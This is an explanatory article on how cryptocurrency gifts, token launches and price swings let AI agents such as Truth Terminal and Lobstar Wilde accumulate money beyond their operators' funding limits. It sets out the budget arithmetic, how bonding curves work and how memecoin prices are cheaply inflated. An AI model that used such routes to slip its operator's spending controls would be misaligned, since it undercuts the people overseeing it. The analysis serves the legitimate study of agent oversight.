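# Cryptocurrency wallets and donations as routes around AI agent funding limits

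## What does a funding limit cover, and why is a crypto wallet different?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out, such as sending messages, running code or buying services. Some agents now have their own money to spend. An agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it, usually wants to limit that money. A funding limit is any rule meant to do this. The simplest is to give the agent a small sum at the start, called its endowment, and nothing more.

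A cryptocurrency wallet weakens this rule because anyone can send money to it without asking the operator, and its holdings can multiply in value. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an account on the social network X that posts text from an AI model. Its wallet came to hold tokens worth more than $1 million (Marino and Juels, 2025, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*).

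### Why experimenters hand over so little

An agent with $500 cannot rent $5,000 worth of servers, and a fraudster cannot take more than $500 from it. Any harm it does by paying for things is limited to what $500 can buy, so the experimenter can cap that harm in advance without predicting what the agent will do wrong.

*Bounded Agents* (2026), a security paper on agents that delegate work to other agents, formalizes this idea. It gives each agent a scope (the resources it may reach) and a budget, and gives each resource a damage score between 0 and 1. A sub-agent inherits whatever its parent has already used up, so the remaining budget can only shrink with each delegation. If an attacker takes over a sub-agent, the harm cannot exceed what its scope and remaining budget allow. The budget is measured in damage points rather than dollars, but the same reasoning applies to an endowment and has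 the same weakness. The proof assumes that consumption only accumulates, so the guarantee would fail if an outsider could top up the budget.

Agents do make the mistakes that such a bound is meant to contain. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers and real payments. In 108 cases a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, and in 52 of them the agent paid again. One of these repeat payments cost a tenth of a cent, on a task with a budget of $0.024. By contrast, an agent named Lobstar Wilde, one of Marino and Juels's examples, set out to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000, which was possible only because it held that much.

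The clearest recent case of a fixed budget in the open world is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), which ran six agents on the public internet for about twelve weeks with an initial balance of $600. Calls to the language model drew down the balance, and an agent that ran out of money counted as dead. None earned enough to keep going, so from 9 May 2026 the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that one agent, sami, had compiled and put on sale. The sum was trivial, but it did not come from the researchers. The researchers also monitored the agents and could halt any of them, so the budget was not the only control.

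### Four limits and one identity

"Budget" can mean several different rules. A limit on the endowment fixes what the operator puts in at the start. A limit on receipts restricts what may come in afterwards, by amount or by sender. A limit on the balance caps what the agent holds at any moment, and a limit on spending caps what goes out, whether per payment, per day or in total. The following identity connects them:

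**balance = endowment + gifts + earnings + price changes − spending**

Every term on the right covers the period from the start of the experiment to the present. Gifts are anything the agent receives without giving something in return, including later top-ups from the operator. Earnings are payments for goods or work. Price changes are gains minus losses on the assets the agent has held. Spending is everything that goes out, including purchases, fees, mistaken transfers and thefts.

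This is bookkeeping, true by definition, but it shows how little an endowment limit fixes: one term out of five. Suppose the agent cannot borrow, so that its balance never falls below zero. Then

total spending ≤ endowment + gifts + earnings + price changes.

The endowment caps total spending only if the other three terms add up to zero or less. An experimenter who relies on a small endowment to limit spending assumes that they do.

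The assumption can be safe in a closed setting. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards, adding the value of what the agent had sold and subtracting the value of what it had bought. One employee could finish with more than $100, but the group's total stayed at $6,900 across all 186 deals because every purchase was a colleague's sale.

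Anthropic's *Project Vend*, in which a Claude model ran a small office shop, set no limit on what the model could earn. The model's instructions gave it an initial balance and stated that it would go bankrupt if that balance fell below $0. Customers paid through the payment app Venmo. A cap on earnings would have made little sense, since Anthropic wanted to test how well an AI could "manage and acquire economic resources".

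A spending limit restricts only the spending it counts. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, the task budget capped what an agent paid for data but not the cost of running the model. On the benchmark's research questions, Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of $0.0068 of data and $2.2028 of computation per question, so more than 99% of the cost fell outside the cap.

### A $500 agent receives $1 million

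In an invented example, an operator gives an agent $500 and lets it spend $50 a day. The agent spends $50 on each of the first two days. On the third morning, a stranger sends it tokens (tradable units on a blockchain) with a paper value of $1 million, which is the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. By the identity, the agent's balance is now 500 + 1,000,000 − 100, or $1,000,400.

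The gift broke neither of the only two limits the operator set, one on the endowment and one on spending. To see whether it would have broken the other kinds of limit, suppose the operator had also banned money from outsiders and capped the balance at $500.

| Limit on | Rule | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Endowment | $500 at the start | Intact: the operator still gave only $500 |
| Receipts | Nothing from outsiders | Broken |
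| Balance | Never above $500 | Broken: $1,000,400 on paper |
| Spending | $50 a day | Intact until the agent spends more than $50 in a day |

So under the original two rules the operator's records show full compliance, and the agent is a millionaire on paper.

The gift leaves the daily limit in place but removes the $500 cap on total spending. At $50 a day, the original endowment would have run out after ten days, ending the experiment. With the gift, the agent can keep spending $50 a day for 20,008 days, almost 55 years.

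The agent often couldn't sell its tokens for the $1 million they are worth on paper, because a large sale pushes the price down. The realisable value, what the holder would get by selling, can be a small fraction of the paper value. But even if the tokens fetch only $20,000, or 2% of their paper value, the agent has 40 times its endowment and can keep running for more than a year.

### What the wallet holds

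The stranger in the example needed nobody's permission because of how a blockchain works. A blockchain is a ledger, or record of who holds what, kept in matching copies on many computers. According to a workshop background paper by NIST (2026), the US standards institute, under normal operation nobody can alter an old entry without detection. Users change the ledger by submitting transactions, signed instructions such as "move 10 units from this address to that one". The computers check the transactions, group them into blocks and add the blocks to the end of the ledger.

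An address is much like an account number, and the ledger records which assets belong to it. Making one takes a few steps of arithmetic. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, software picks a random 256-bit number, the private key. From the private key it computes a second number, the public key, and from that a shorter code, the address. Each computation is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, so an operator can publish an address without revealing the private key.

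Whoever has the private key can authorise payments from the address. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls this a poor fit for autonomous agents, because possession of the key amounts to unilateral control. If the $50 rule above is only a sentence in the agent's instructions and the agent holds the key, nothing on the blockchain stops the agent from spending the whole balance. The paper recommends placing caps and lists of approved payees as close to the wallet as possible, where they still work if the software directing the agent misbehaves.

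A crypto wallet is software or a device that stores private keys, displays balances and signs transactions. It doesn't hold the assets themselves, which are entries on the ledger. Users can keep the keys in their own wallets or leave them with a custodian, a company that stores keys for its customers (Lesavre, Varin and Yaga, *Blockchain Networks*, 2021).

They also explain that some tokens are native to a blockchain, as ether is to Ethereum, and that users create the rest with smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run when a transaction calls them. A smart contract can hold assets and pay them out by its own rules. Since anyone can publish a smart contract that issues a new token, an address can receive types of assets that did not exist when the operator wrote the funding limit.

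A stablecoin is a token whose issuer tries to hold it at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The agents in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues paid for data in USDC, a stablecoin. If an agent's endowment is in stablecoins and the agent does not trade them for something else, the price-change term of the identity stays close to zero. Issuers of some stablecoins can also freeze them at a given address, which nobody can do with ether.

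### Why the holder cannot refuse

Nobody checks the identity of a person who creates a crypto address, because creating one involves nobody else. A laptop can generate an address offline, and the address need not appear on the ledger until someone sends something to it. An AI agent that can run code can create one as easily as a person can. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the features of cryptocurrency that bear directly on AI. US rules have partly adapted to this ability, since 2013 guidance from the Treasury's financial-crimes unit treats exchanges, but not ordinary holders, as money transmitters.

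All this describes permissionless blockchains, which are open to anyone. An organisation can also run a permissioned blockchain, where it decides who takes part and can block transactions. An experimenter could keep strangers' money out by putting an agent on one, but the agent would then lose access to most of the services and people that take cryptocurrency.

Receiving tokens is also one-sided, because the recipient doesn't have to agree to the transfer or even have wallet software running. A stranger needs only the recipient's address to send tokens, and on a permissionless blockchain addresses and their balances are normally public. The computers on the network check that the sender's signature is valid and that the sender holds enough tokens, then lower the sender's balance and raise the recipient's.

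If the agent's wallet is a smart contract, its code can reject certain incoming payments. A token's contract can bar particular addresses, and a custodian can decline to credit a deposit to a customer. The holder of an ordinary address can only react after the balance has risen, by sending the tokens back or leaving them untouched. The operator cannot count on having the transfer cancelled either, although how hard it is to reverse depends on the blockchain and the token.

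A bank account does not hold the gifts term at zero either, since a stranger who knows the account number can usually pay into it and few account holders approve each deposit beforehand. But every payment passes through the bank, which Marino and Juels describe as a chokepoint: it must identify its customers, it can halt payments or freeze the account, and it can often reverse a transfer made in error. An operator who finds an unexplained million dollars in the account can call the bank. A deposit in dollars also stays the same number of dollars from week to week, whereas a token already in a wallet can rise tenfold in value.

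A small endowment is implicitly modeled on a prepaid card that nobody can reload. The issuer loads the card once, strangers and customers cannot add money to it, and its dollars do not change in price. Gifts, earnings and price changes are therefore all zero, and the identity reduces to balance = endowment − spending. An agent with $500 on such a card can spend no more than $500, even if the operator sets no other rule. A reloadable card can also receive gifts and earnings, up to the issuer's maximum.

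## How did Truth Terminal come to hold millions?

When Truth Terminal began posting on X in June 2024, it had no money and no wallet. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in bitcoin. From October strangers sent it memecoins, which are tokens whose price depends on attention to a joke, a person or a story. By January 2025 its holding of one memecoin, Fartcoin, was worth about $32 million on paper. Nearly all of this wealth came from gifts and the rise in their price, so a strict limit on the endowment would not have prevented it.

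### The bitcoin grant

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, a web designer and AI researcher in New Zealand, opened a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model converse without end. Some of the conversations turned to goatse, an obscene image from the early web, and to a mock religion built around it. Ayrey then fine-tuned (trained further) a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open model. According to *Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2024, he trained it on about 500 of the strangest conversations and a paper on AI-made religions that he had drafted with Claude. He gave the model a simulated command line with a command for posting on X, and the first posts appeared on 17 June.

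The account had a few dozen followers when Andreessen found it, The Information reported. Ayrey had posted a picture of the model's plans for a hypothetical $5 million, and on 8 July Andreessen wrote "FREE @truth_terminal". Over the next two days he negotiated with the account in public posts. The model's requests were for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for "financial security", according to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*. Its posts also included a proposal for a future token that only people who had interacted enough with the account could buy. Andreessen accepted the terms, asked for a bitcoin address and sent the money.

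Ayrey confirmed that month that he had created the receiving wallet, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*. Andreessen later gave his version on a podcast, translated in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024). He said the model had been writing as though it owned a bitcoin wallet when none existed, so Ayrey built one. Andreessen also acknowledged that paying the bot amounted to paying Ayrey. The first $1,000 went to Ayrey for an image generator, which let the account post pictures, leaving $49,000.

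### The night of 10 October

For the next three months the account posted mostly jokes and goatse prophecy, with a single mention of a planned token called TRUTH. Then a stranger made one first. The reconstruction in *Truth Terminal* gives the times, though not the time zone:

- 10:11 pm, 10 October 2024: Truth Terminal posts about an invented species, "Goatseus Maximus".
- 11:17 pm: an X user links a newly created token of almost the same name, GOAT, to the account.
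- 1:16 am, 11 October: Ayrey asks the account whether it endorses the token and would buy any.
- 1:28 am: Truth Terminal endorses it.

The model contributed only a name to the creation of the GOAT token. The creator, who remains anonymous, made it with pump.fun, a website for making tokens on the Solana blockchain. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) gives the same order of events, in which the model's posts inspired the token, an anonymous user created it, and the endorsement came afterwards. Ayrey also wrote on X that someone else had made GOAT and tagged the account.

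The Information described the endorsement as unprompted by Ayrey, but Truth Terminal wrote "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana" in response to a question he had asked twelve minutes earlier.

Traders also coaxed a Solana address out of the chatbot and sent it nearly two million GOAT, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal’s largest holding*. That was roughly 0.2% of the supply of about a billion. The traders had a motive to give, because people who held GOAT stood to gain whenever the account promoted it. Squiffs described buyers pressing the account to promote the coin in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*.

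### From thousands to millions on paper

A token's market value is its latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. The "$300 million" in headlines about an AI coin was GOAT's market value, and Truth Terminal held only a small fraction of the tokens. The table lists GOAT's market value separately from Truth Terminal's holdings and excludes the bitcoin and Ayrey's own tokens.

| Date | Market value of all GOAT | Paper value of Truth Terminal's tokens |
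|---|---|---|
| 10 October 2024 | $4,000 to $5,000 at launch | None |
| 17 October | $278 million, after a peak of $300 million | Hundreds of thousands of dollars in GOAT |
| About 23 October | $725 million | More than $1 million in total |
| Late October | More than $800 million | About $1.6 million in GOAT, plus $4.4 million in a token called SCOOP |
| Mid-November | More than $1 billion | About $2 million in GOAT |
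| 21–23 January 2025 | About $316 million | About $32 million in Fartcoin before a private sale, over $7 million after it |

On 17 October, DL News correctly reported that the AI "isn't a millionaire". Six days later it was one, according to an estimate in The Defiant's *GOAT Token Sparks Innovation in the Memecoin Trenches*. The rise in GOAT's price alone could account for this, as the market value of two million GOAT rose from about $556,000 to $1.45 million between those dates.

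The GOAT figures for late October and mid-November are estimates based on the market values that Blockworks and *Truth Terminal* reported, and on the assumption that the wallet still held all the GOAT it had received.

Ayrey also held GOAT. Around 22 October, when the token's total value was $450 million, Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* reported that his wallet and Truth Terminal's together held about 0.3% of the supply, all of it received as gifts. That share was worth about $1.35 million. If Truth Terminal held nearly 0.2%, Ayrey held a little over 0.1%, worth about half a million dollars. He had told people that he was keeping his stake "deliberately low" so that the meme would not capture him too.

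Fans searching the old Claude conversations found a passage in which the model sketched a token called SCOOP and asked for half the supply. Someone created the token and sent half of it to Truth Terminal's wallet. At quoted prices, those tokens were worth over $7 million that morning and $4.4 million when Blockworks published its report, but no one could have sold half of all SCOOP near the quoted price. By the time of the report, the wallet had received more than 300 kinds of token, most of them close to worthless.

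### One gift of Fartcoin

Truth Terminal's holdings of Fartcoin, another Solana memecoin, were worth far more than all of this. It reportedly received 20 million Fartcoin on 18 October 2024. Figures from January 2025 can be used to check how much of its later fortune came from that gift.

That month Ayrey sold most of the Fartcoin privately, for $25 million according to *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* (Amaral, 2025). The wallet kept Fartcoin worth over $7.4 million, according to *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva), which brings the total to about $32.4 million.

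The market price gives another way to estimate the total. CoinGape's *GOAT Price Pumps 16% As Truth Terminal Dumps FARTCOIN For Goatseus Maximus* (2025) mentions another holder who swapped 902,374 Fartcoin worth $1.2 million, or $1.33 each. The price had just fallen by about 16% in a day, so it was about $1.58 the day before. At that price, 20 million Fartcoin would be worth $31.6 million.

The match is closer than such rough data would normally produce, because the valuations come from different moments and the private buyer may have paid less than the market price. But it is good evidence that the gift accounts for roughly the whole Fartcoin holding. That holding was most of the fortune. At January prices, the nearly two million GOAT were worth about $0.6 million. Even if SCOOP had kept its late-October value of $4.4 million, a generous assumption for a memecoin, Fartcoin would have made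 up about 87% of the three tokens' combined value.

Most of the $32 million also appeared after the gift arrived. GOAT was the wallet's largest holding until SCOOP overtook it in late October, so the 20 million Fartcoin must have been worth less than the GOAT at that point, which was about $1.6 million, or 8 cents per Fartcoin. By January, Fartcoin's price had risen about twentyfold or more. On these figures, some $30 million of the fortune came from price changes while the tokens sat in the wallet.

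### The private sale and the foundation

In early January 2025, Ayrey and a finance committee for Truth Terminal discussed how to manage the wallet without disrupting the market for its tokens. They accepted an anonymous offer to buy Fartcoin off-exchange and completed the sale around midday GMT on 21 January. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would move the price, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). Jakobson's *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* quotes Ayrey's wording of this condition, that the tokens be "held responsibly".

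The sale drew little attention until Ayrey described it on X. Fartcoin then fell 13% in a day by Amaral's figures and more than 16% by CoinGape's. Other cryptocurrencies were falling at the same time, so the announcement may explain only part of the drop. GOAT rose 16% despite the wider decline, after Ayrey disclosed that some of the proceeds had gone into buying more of it.

That purchase put Ayrey in an awkward position because he owned GOAT and stood to profit if its price rose. He pledged to donate his GOAT to Truth Terminal when circumstances allowed, but gave no date.

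He also announced a foundation to hold Truth Terminal's wallets and intellectual property. He compared the arrangement to a guardianship or conservatorship and called it a short-term solution; the eventual aim was for Truth Terminal to be autonomous. A council of people he considered highly ethical would act as the AI's agents and advocates. Truth Terminal's request to Andreessen in July 2024 had been for one processor. According to ChainCatcher's summary of the post announcing the foundation, the foundation could now afford to hire a team, award grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

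The unsold Fartcoin moved to a new address, where Ayrey could sell it to fund running costs and further development. An earlier migration of the treasury had already worried people who held the same tokens. In June 2025 Andreessen's firm, a16z, gave Ayrey a grant under a program for open-source AI. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025) announced the grant in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, naming Ayrey as the recipient, with the account's handle in brackets, but giving no amount.

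After the January sale, the treasury consisted of the GOAT, the smaller tokens, whatever remained of the $25 million, and over $7.4 million in Fartcoin. Those values are nearly two years old and are a poor guide to the treasury's worth today. GOAT, for example, lost about two-thirds of its market value between mid-November 2024 and late January 2025.

### Did an AI turn $50,000 into millions?

The popular version of the story spread on Tuesday 15 October 2024. An X account known for alarming posts about AI wrote that Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 to help it escape, and that the agent had now spawned a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Many readers concluded that the bot had created GOAT. DL News reported that the token had doubled by the end of the day. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reported that GOAT passed $150 million on Monday and $225 million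 on Tuesday, a rise closer to 50%.

Andreessen replied the same day that he had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none of it. He described the $50,000 as an unconditional personal research grant to the account and its creator.

The bitcoin could not have grown into Truth Terminal's fortune. Bitcoin's price slightly less than doubled between July 2024 and January 2025, so the remaining $49,000 would have grown to less than $100,000 if left alone. The Fartcoin was worth more than 300 times as much. The tokens that made the money were gifts from strangers, and there is no sign that Ayrey or the model traded the bitcoin for them.

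Truth Terminal had already included a token launch in its pitch before Andreessen paid anything. Yet Horowitz and Andreessen (2024), in *Truth Terminal*, their summary of the podcast, wrote that the grant "sparked" the bot's ambition to launch a token, which eventually led to GOAT.

The grant did attract attention. Andreessen's posts lifted the account out of obscurity, and by late October it had 113,000 followers. His money also gave GOAT a story that was easy to repeat. It is harder to say how much of GOAT's rise to credit to him. Squiffs noted that interest in the account had been fading before the token appeared, and GOAT was already worth about $150 million when the viral post went out. But many of the early buyers must have known about the grant, since it was the most famous thing that had happened to Truth Terminal. I don't think the evidence shows that the grant was either necessary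 to GOAT's rise or irrelevant to it.

### What Ayrey decided and what the model wrote

The model wrote the posts, but Ayrey had a say in which ones appeared. In July 2024 he said that the tweets were the model's own and that he filtered them "for isms and infohazards", meaning bigotry and dangerous information. Blockworks reported in October that he approved the posts. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he described a closer involvement to Agnew, in which the model produces branches, or alternative continuations of a text, and he picks some and generates further text from them. Squiffs was therefore wrong to describe the profile as "controlled entirely by artificial intelligence".

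It is less clear whether he checked every post in advance. In October he said he had deleted only two posts, both showing the original goatse picture. He would hardly have let those through if he had seen them beforehand, so he probably checked posts more strictly at some times than at others.

The model also influenced Ayrey, who told Agnew that its humor had persuaded him to act on its behalf. Traders shaped what the model wrote, because it read replies to its posts. After GOAT became popular, they flooded the account with mentions of their tokens, and Ayrey complained that all of the model's branches were now "coin shilling", or promotion. He said he would have to rethink how it handled mentions.

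Blockworks guessed that Ayrey had nudged Truth Terminal toward Andreessen. But The Information reported that Andreessen followed the bot and started chatting with it himself, so that guess isn't needed to explain how they made contact.

Ayrey and the people he had chosen controlled the money. They decided on the Fartcoin sale, the GOAT purchase and the move to a foundation. Ayrey had created the bitcoin wallet and, it appears, the Solana one. In late October the model still could not sign transactions, so it could post that it wanted a token, but a person had to buy it.

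Truth Terminal's posts alone could still move other people's money. On 21 October, after Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, offered it a wallet, the account replied by asking what species "Russell" was. Russell was apparently Armstrong's dog, according to Protos' *Did ‘AI’ Truth Terminal just pump and dump a coin named $RUSSELL?*. A token called RUSSELL rose 30% within hours. Blockchain records in Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) show that one trader bought $7,500 of it two minutes before the post and made a $20,000 profit over the next two hours. The timing suggests that the trader knew about the post in advance, which is possible if a person sees posts before they go out. But the records show only the trader's address, and a lucky guess would look the same in them.

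At the end of October, hackers briefly took over Ayrey's X account, used it to promote their own tokens, and made thousands of dollars. They didn't need the private keys to Truth Terminal's wallet, because traders were by then watching Ayrey for hints about what to buy next.

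## How do token launches and gifts bring money to an AI account?

Strangers made the tokens that enriched Truth Terminal. Anyone can create a token about an AI account, send the account part of the supply and direct trading fees to its wallet without asking the operator. In February 2026 this happened to Lobstar Wilde, the agent that gave away about $450,000 in tokens when it meant to send a small tip. Even so, its wallet grew from $50,000 to more than $300,000 in three days. Most agents with their own tokens collect far less.

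### From a new token to a trading pool

Creating a token on pump.fun, the website where a stranger made GOAT, requires a name and a picture and takes a few seconds. Blockworks' *Pump.fun* lists no fee, while DEXTools' *What Is Pump.fun* (2026) mentions a charge of 0.02 SOL. SOL, the native currency of the Solana blockchain, was worth about $80 in February 2026, so the charge was less than $2. Each new token has a fixed supply of 1 billion.

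The website's smart contract sells about 793 million of these tokens along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as people buy. Mobula, a blockchain data company, sets out the formula in its documentation. The contract keeps two running counts, S for SOL and T for tokens. A buyer who pays s SOL gets

**tokens received = s × T / (S + s)**

Each purchase adds the payment to S and subtracts the tokens sold from T, which keeps S × T constant. The price at any moment is S divided by T, so every purchase raises it.

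S starts at 30 SOL, although nobody has paid anything yet, and T starts at about 1,073 million tokens, 280 million more than the contract has for sale. Mobula explains that without these "virtual" reserves, the first buyer could take every token for pennies. Before fees, the first SOL buys 34.6 million tokens and the last buys about 2.5 million, as the price rises roughly 15-fold. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading*, point out that a curve of this shape automatically penalises late buyers.

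The curve sells out once buyers have paid in about 85 SOL. According to Trojan, which sells trading software, the contract then puts that SOL and the remaining 207 million tokens into a liquidity pool, a smart contract that holds two assets and trades one for the other with anyone. This pool uses the same constant-product rule, and its opening price matches the last price on the curve. At that price the whole supply has a market value of about 411 SOL ($33,000), although buyers have paid in only about 85 SOL ($6,800). DEXTools estimates that about 1% of tokens reach this stage.

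Some launch systems cater to AI agents, so an agent that uses one doesn't need a stranger to start a token for it. Virtuals Protocol gives each agent a blockchain wallet and sells the agent's token on a bonding curve priced in the platform's own currency. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that more than 17,000 agents had launched there by September 2025. ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for building agents, includes a "Token Launcher" agent that creates memecoins, manages their trading pools and runs the publicity, according to Marino and Juels.

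### Four ways to gain from a token

The first way is to keep some of the tokens at creation. On pump.fun the whole supply goes to the curve and the pool, so creators get no free share and have to buy like anyone else, but they can buy first. By the formula above, the first 50 million tokens, or 5% of the supply, cost about 1.5 SOL, or $120.

Pump.fun labels the creator's wallet, so traders can see when the creator holds a large stake and avoid the token. Luo and colleagues describe how creators get around this by funding several new wallets, launching the token and having bots buy through those wallets in the same block. This makes the buyers look unconnected to the creator and each other. For the same reason, an outsider often can't rule out that the "fans" who launched an AI account's token were the account's operator.

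The second way is a share of trading fees. Pump.fun used to pay creators a flat 0.05% of trading volume. In September 2025 it switched to a sliding scale, described in Blockworks' *Pump.fun adopts dynamic fee model as market share surges past Bonk*. A creator now gets 0.95% while the token's market value is below $300,000, and the share shrinks to 0.05% above $20 million. A million dollars of trading earns the creator $9,500 at the top rate and $500 at the bottom.

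Fees can be easier for an agent to spend than tokens. Metaplex's *Launch Types*, which describes a similar launch system, specifies that creator fees come out of the SOL side of each trade. An agent that receives SOL can spend it at close to face value without first finding a buyer for a memecoin.

The third way is to receive tokens from other people, and the fourth is to hold a token whose price rises after the account posts about it.

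| Source of money | What has to happen | Must the agent or operator act? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept at creation | The agent or operator launches the token and buys early | Yes |
| Share of trading fees | The creator names the agent's wallet as recipient, and people trade | Only if the agent or operator is the creator |
| Tokens from others | Someone sends them to the agent's address | No |
| Price rise after a post | The wallet already holds the token, and the account posts about it | Yes, though prices also rise without a post |

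Selling the tokens always takes a decision by whoever controls the wallet.

Lobstar Wilde gained in at least two of these ways at once. Its operator is Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee according to OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, written under the name pashpashpash, he says he gave the agent $50,000, an X account and access to trading tools, and told it to have fun. Within hours it had thousands of followers. Without being asked, strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, named the agent's wallet as the fee recipient and sent it 5% of the supply.

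The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for people who begged in its replies, then mocking them in public. The posts attracted traders, whose trades paid fees into the wallet. Then a software crash erased the agent's record of what it owned. When a man asked for 4 SOL to treat his uncle's tetanus, the agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR, saw 52 million tokens in its wallet and mistook them all for the ones it had just bought. It sent him all of them, including those strangers had given it.

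That mistake drew more traders. Pash writes that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day. The gifted tokens were gone by then, so most of the $250,000 increase probably came from fees, although he gives no breakdown and the agent could also have made money by trading. Even at pump.fun's top rate, earning $250,000 in fees would require about $26 million of trading.

### What a holding would fetch

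In a pool, the constant-product rule determines how far realisable value falls short of paper value. Suppose a pool contains S SOL and T tokens, and someone sells h tokens into it. The pool now has T + h tokens. To keep the product constant, its SOL must fall to S × T / (T + h), and the seller receives the difference:

**proceeds = S × h / (T + h)**

The paper value of the same tokens was h × S / T. Dividing the proceeds by the paper value gives the fraction that the seller gets, before fees:

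**realisable value / paper value = T / (T + h)**

In a pool with 1,000 SOL and 200 million tokens, a holding of 20 million tokens is worth 100 SOL on paper but sells for 90.9. A holding of 200 million is worth 1,000 SOL on paper but sells for 500, and selling it cuts the price by three quarters. Splitting the sale into smaller ones makes no difference unless new buyers arrive in between.

The formula also limits how much large holders can get by selling. A pool can't contain more tokens than the rest of the supply, so someone who owns half of all the tokens, as Truth Terminal did with SCOOP, can sell them to the pool for at most half their paper value.

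The gap widens as the price rises, because buyers push the price up by taking tokens out of the pool. The table shows this for a gift of 50 million tokens, 5% of the supply, with a pool that opened on pump.fun's terms. The figures are based on the assumption that assets enter and leave the pool only through trades.

| Price since the pool opened | Paper value | Sale proceeds | Fraction realised |
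|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 20.5 SOL | 16.5 SOL | 81% |
| Up 100-fold | 2,053 SOL | 601 SOL | 29% |
| Up 10,000-fold | 205,300 SOL | 8,160 SOL | 4% |

After the holding's value on paper rises 10,000-fold, the holder could sell it for only about 500 times as much as at the start. That is still 8,160 SOL, or more than $650,000 at $80 each, from a gift that may have cost the giver $120.

The man with the uncle ran into this problem. SolanaFloor valued his 53 million LOBSTAR at $441,000 and reported that he sold them all within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of their paper value. ForkLog put the paper value at about $250,000, which would make it 16%. If the token traded only in a standard pump.fun pool, the formula predicts that the sale would have brought in about $87,000 at SolanaFloor's valuation. He got less than half of that, perhaps because other holders were selling too.

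A holder can get more for its tokens by finding a buyer outside the pool, as Truth Terminal's finance committee did with its Fartcoin. Large tokens also trade in several places, with more money available to buy them.

The same arithmetic lets people inflate a token's price cheaply. If a pool holds $54 alongside its tokens, spending another $54 on tokens doubles the money and halves the tokens, so the price quadruples. So does the paper value of every existing token, including any in an agent's wallet. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream* (Mongardini and Mei, 2025) identified 72 cases in which a few traders had more than doubled a memecoin's price within a day through small purchases. The median amount spent was $54, and in half of the cases the price rose more than sixfold.

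Of the 47 memecoins in the study's data with reported market values above $1 billion, more than half had less than $1,000 available in their pools. One, called catgirl, had a reported market value of $151 billion but almost nothing in its pool to trade against.

### Why people give

People send money to an AI account for at least four reasons. One is to fund research. Andreessen described the bitcoin he sent as a research grant, and the later award from his firm was one too. Grants usually arrive in a currency the recipient can spend at face value, and they come from someone the operator can identify and talk to.

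Tokens sent in the hope of promotion are far more common. The giver doesn't need an explicit deal, because an account that owns a token has a reason to talk about it, and traders know this. The first buyer of a pump.fun token pays about 3.1 SOL, or $250, for a tenth of the supply. If the buyer sends half of that to a famous AI account, they have spent about $125 on advertising and still own the other half. If the token then reached the price that SolanaFloor's figures imply for LOBSTAR, the buyer's half would be worth more than $400,000 on paper. Most such tokens end up close to worthless, but the low cost lets a person try many times.

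Promoters also give tokens away to make them look popular. Mongardini and Mei describe creators who spread tokens across many wallets they secretly control, so that ownership looks wide. A gift to a well-known AI account can serve a similar purpose, since people can see that a famous account holds the token.

Other people pay for the entertainment. Strangers begged and insulted Lobstar Wilde to see how it would respond, and Pash writes that people who called it an idiot set off trades, which paid it fees. Some of them must also have hoped to profit. A blockchain records the amount and addresses of each transaction but not the reason for it, so nobody can say how much of the wallet's income came from amusement and how much from speculation.

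### A charity fundraiser on ordinary platforms

Charity is the motive for giving with the best-documented test. AI Village, a project of the group AI Digest, gives AI agents their own computers and streams what they do. In its first season, in spring 2025, four agents raised money for a charity of their choice, running for about two hours a day over 30 days. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium through JustGiving, an ordinary donation website. According to the agents' closing appeal, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the first charity had 17 supporters and the second had 9. The total of $1,984 was 28.3% of their $7,000 goal.

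The agents did much of the work themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the first donation page, opened a Twitter account, sent a press release and answered questions from the public. But people helped throughout. Viewers could talk to the agents in a shared chat, and the organisers had to urge the agents to stop writing documents and progress trackers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried to thank donors by email, it made up an address, and a person had to tell it the address didn't exist.

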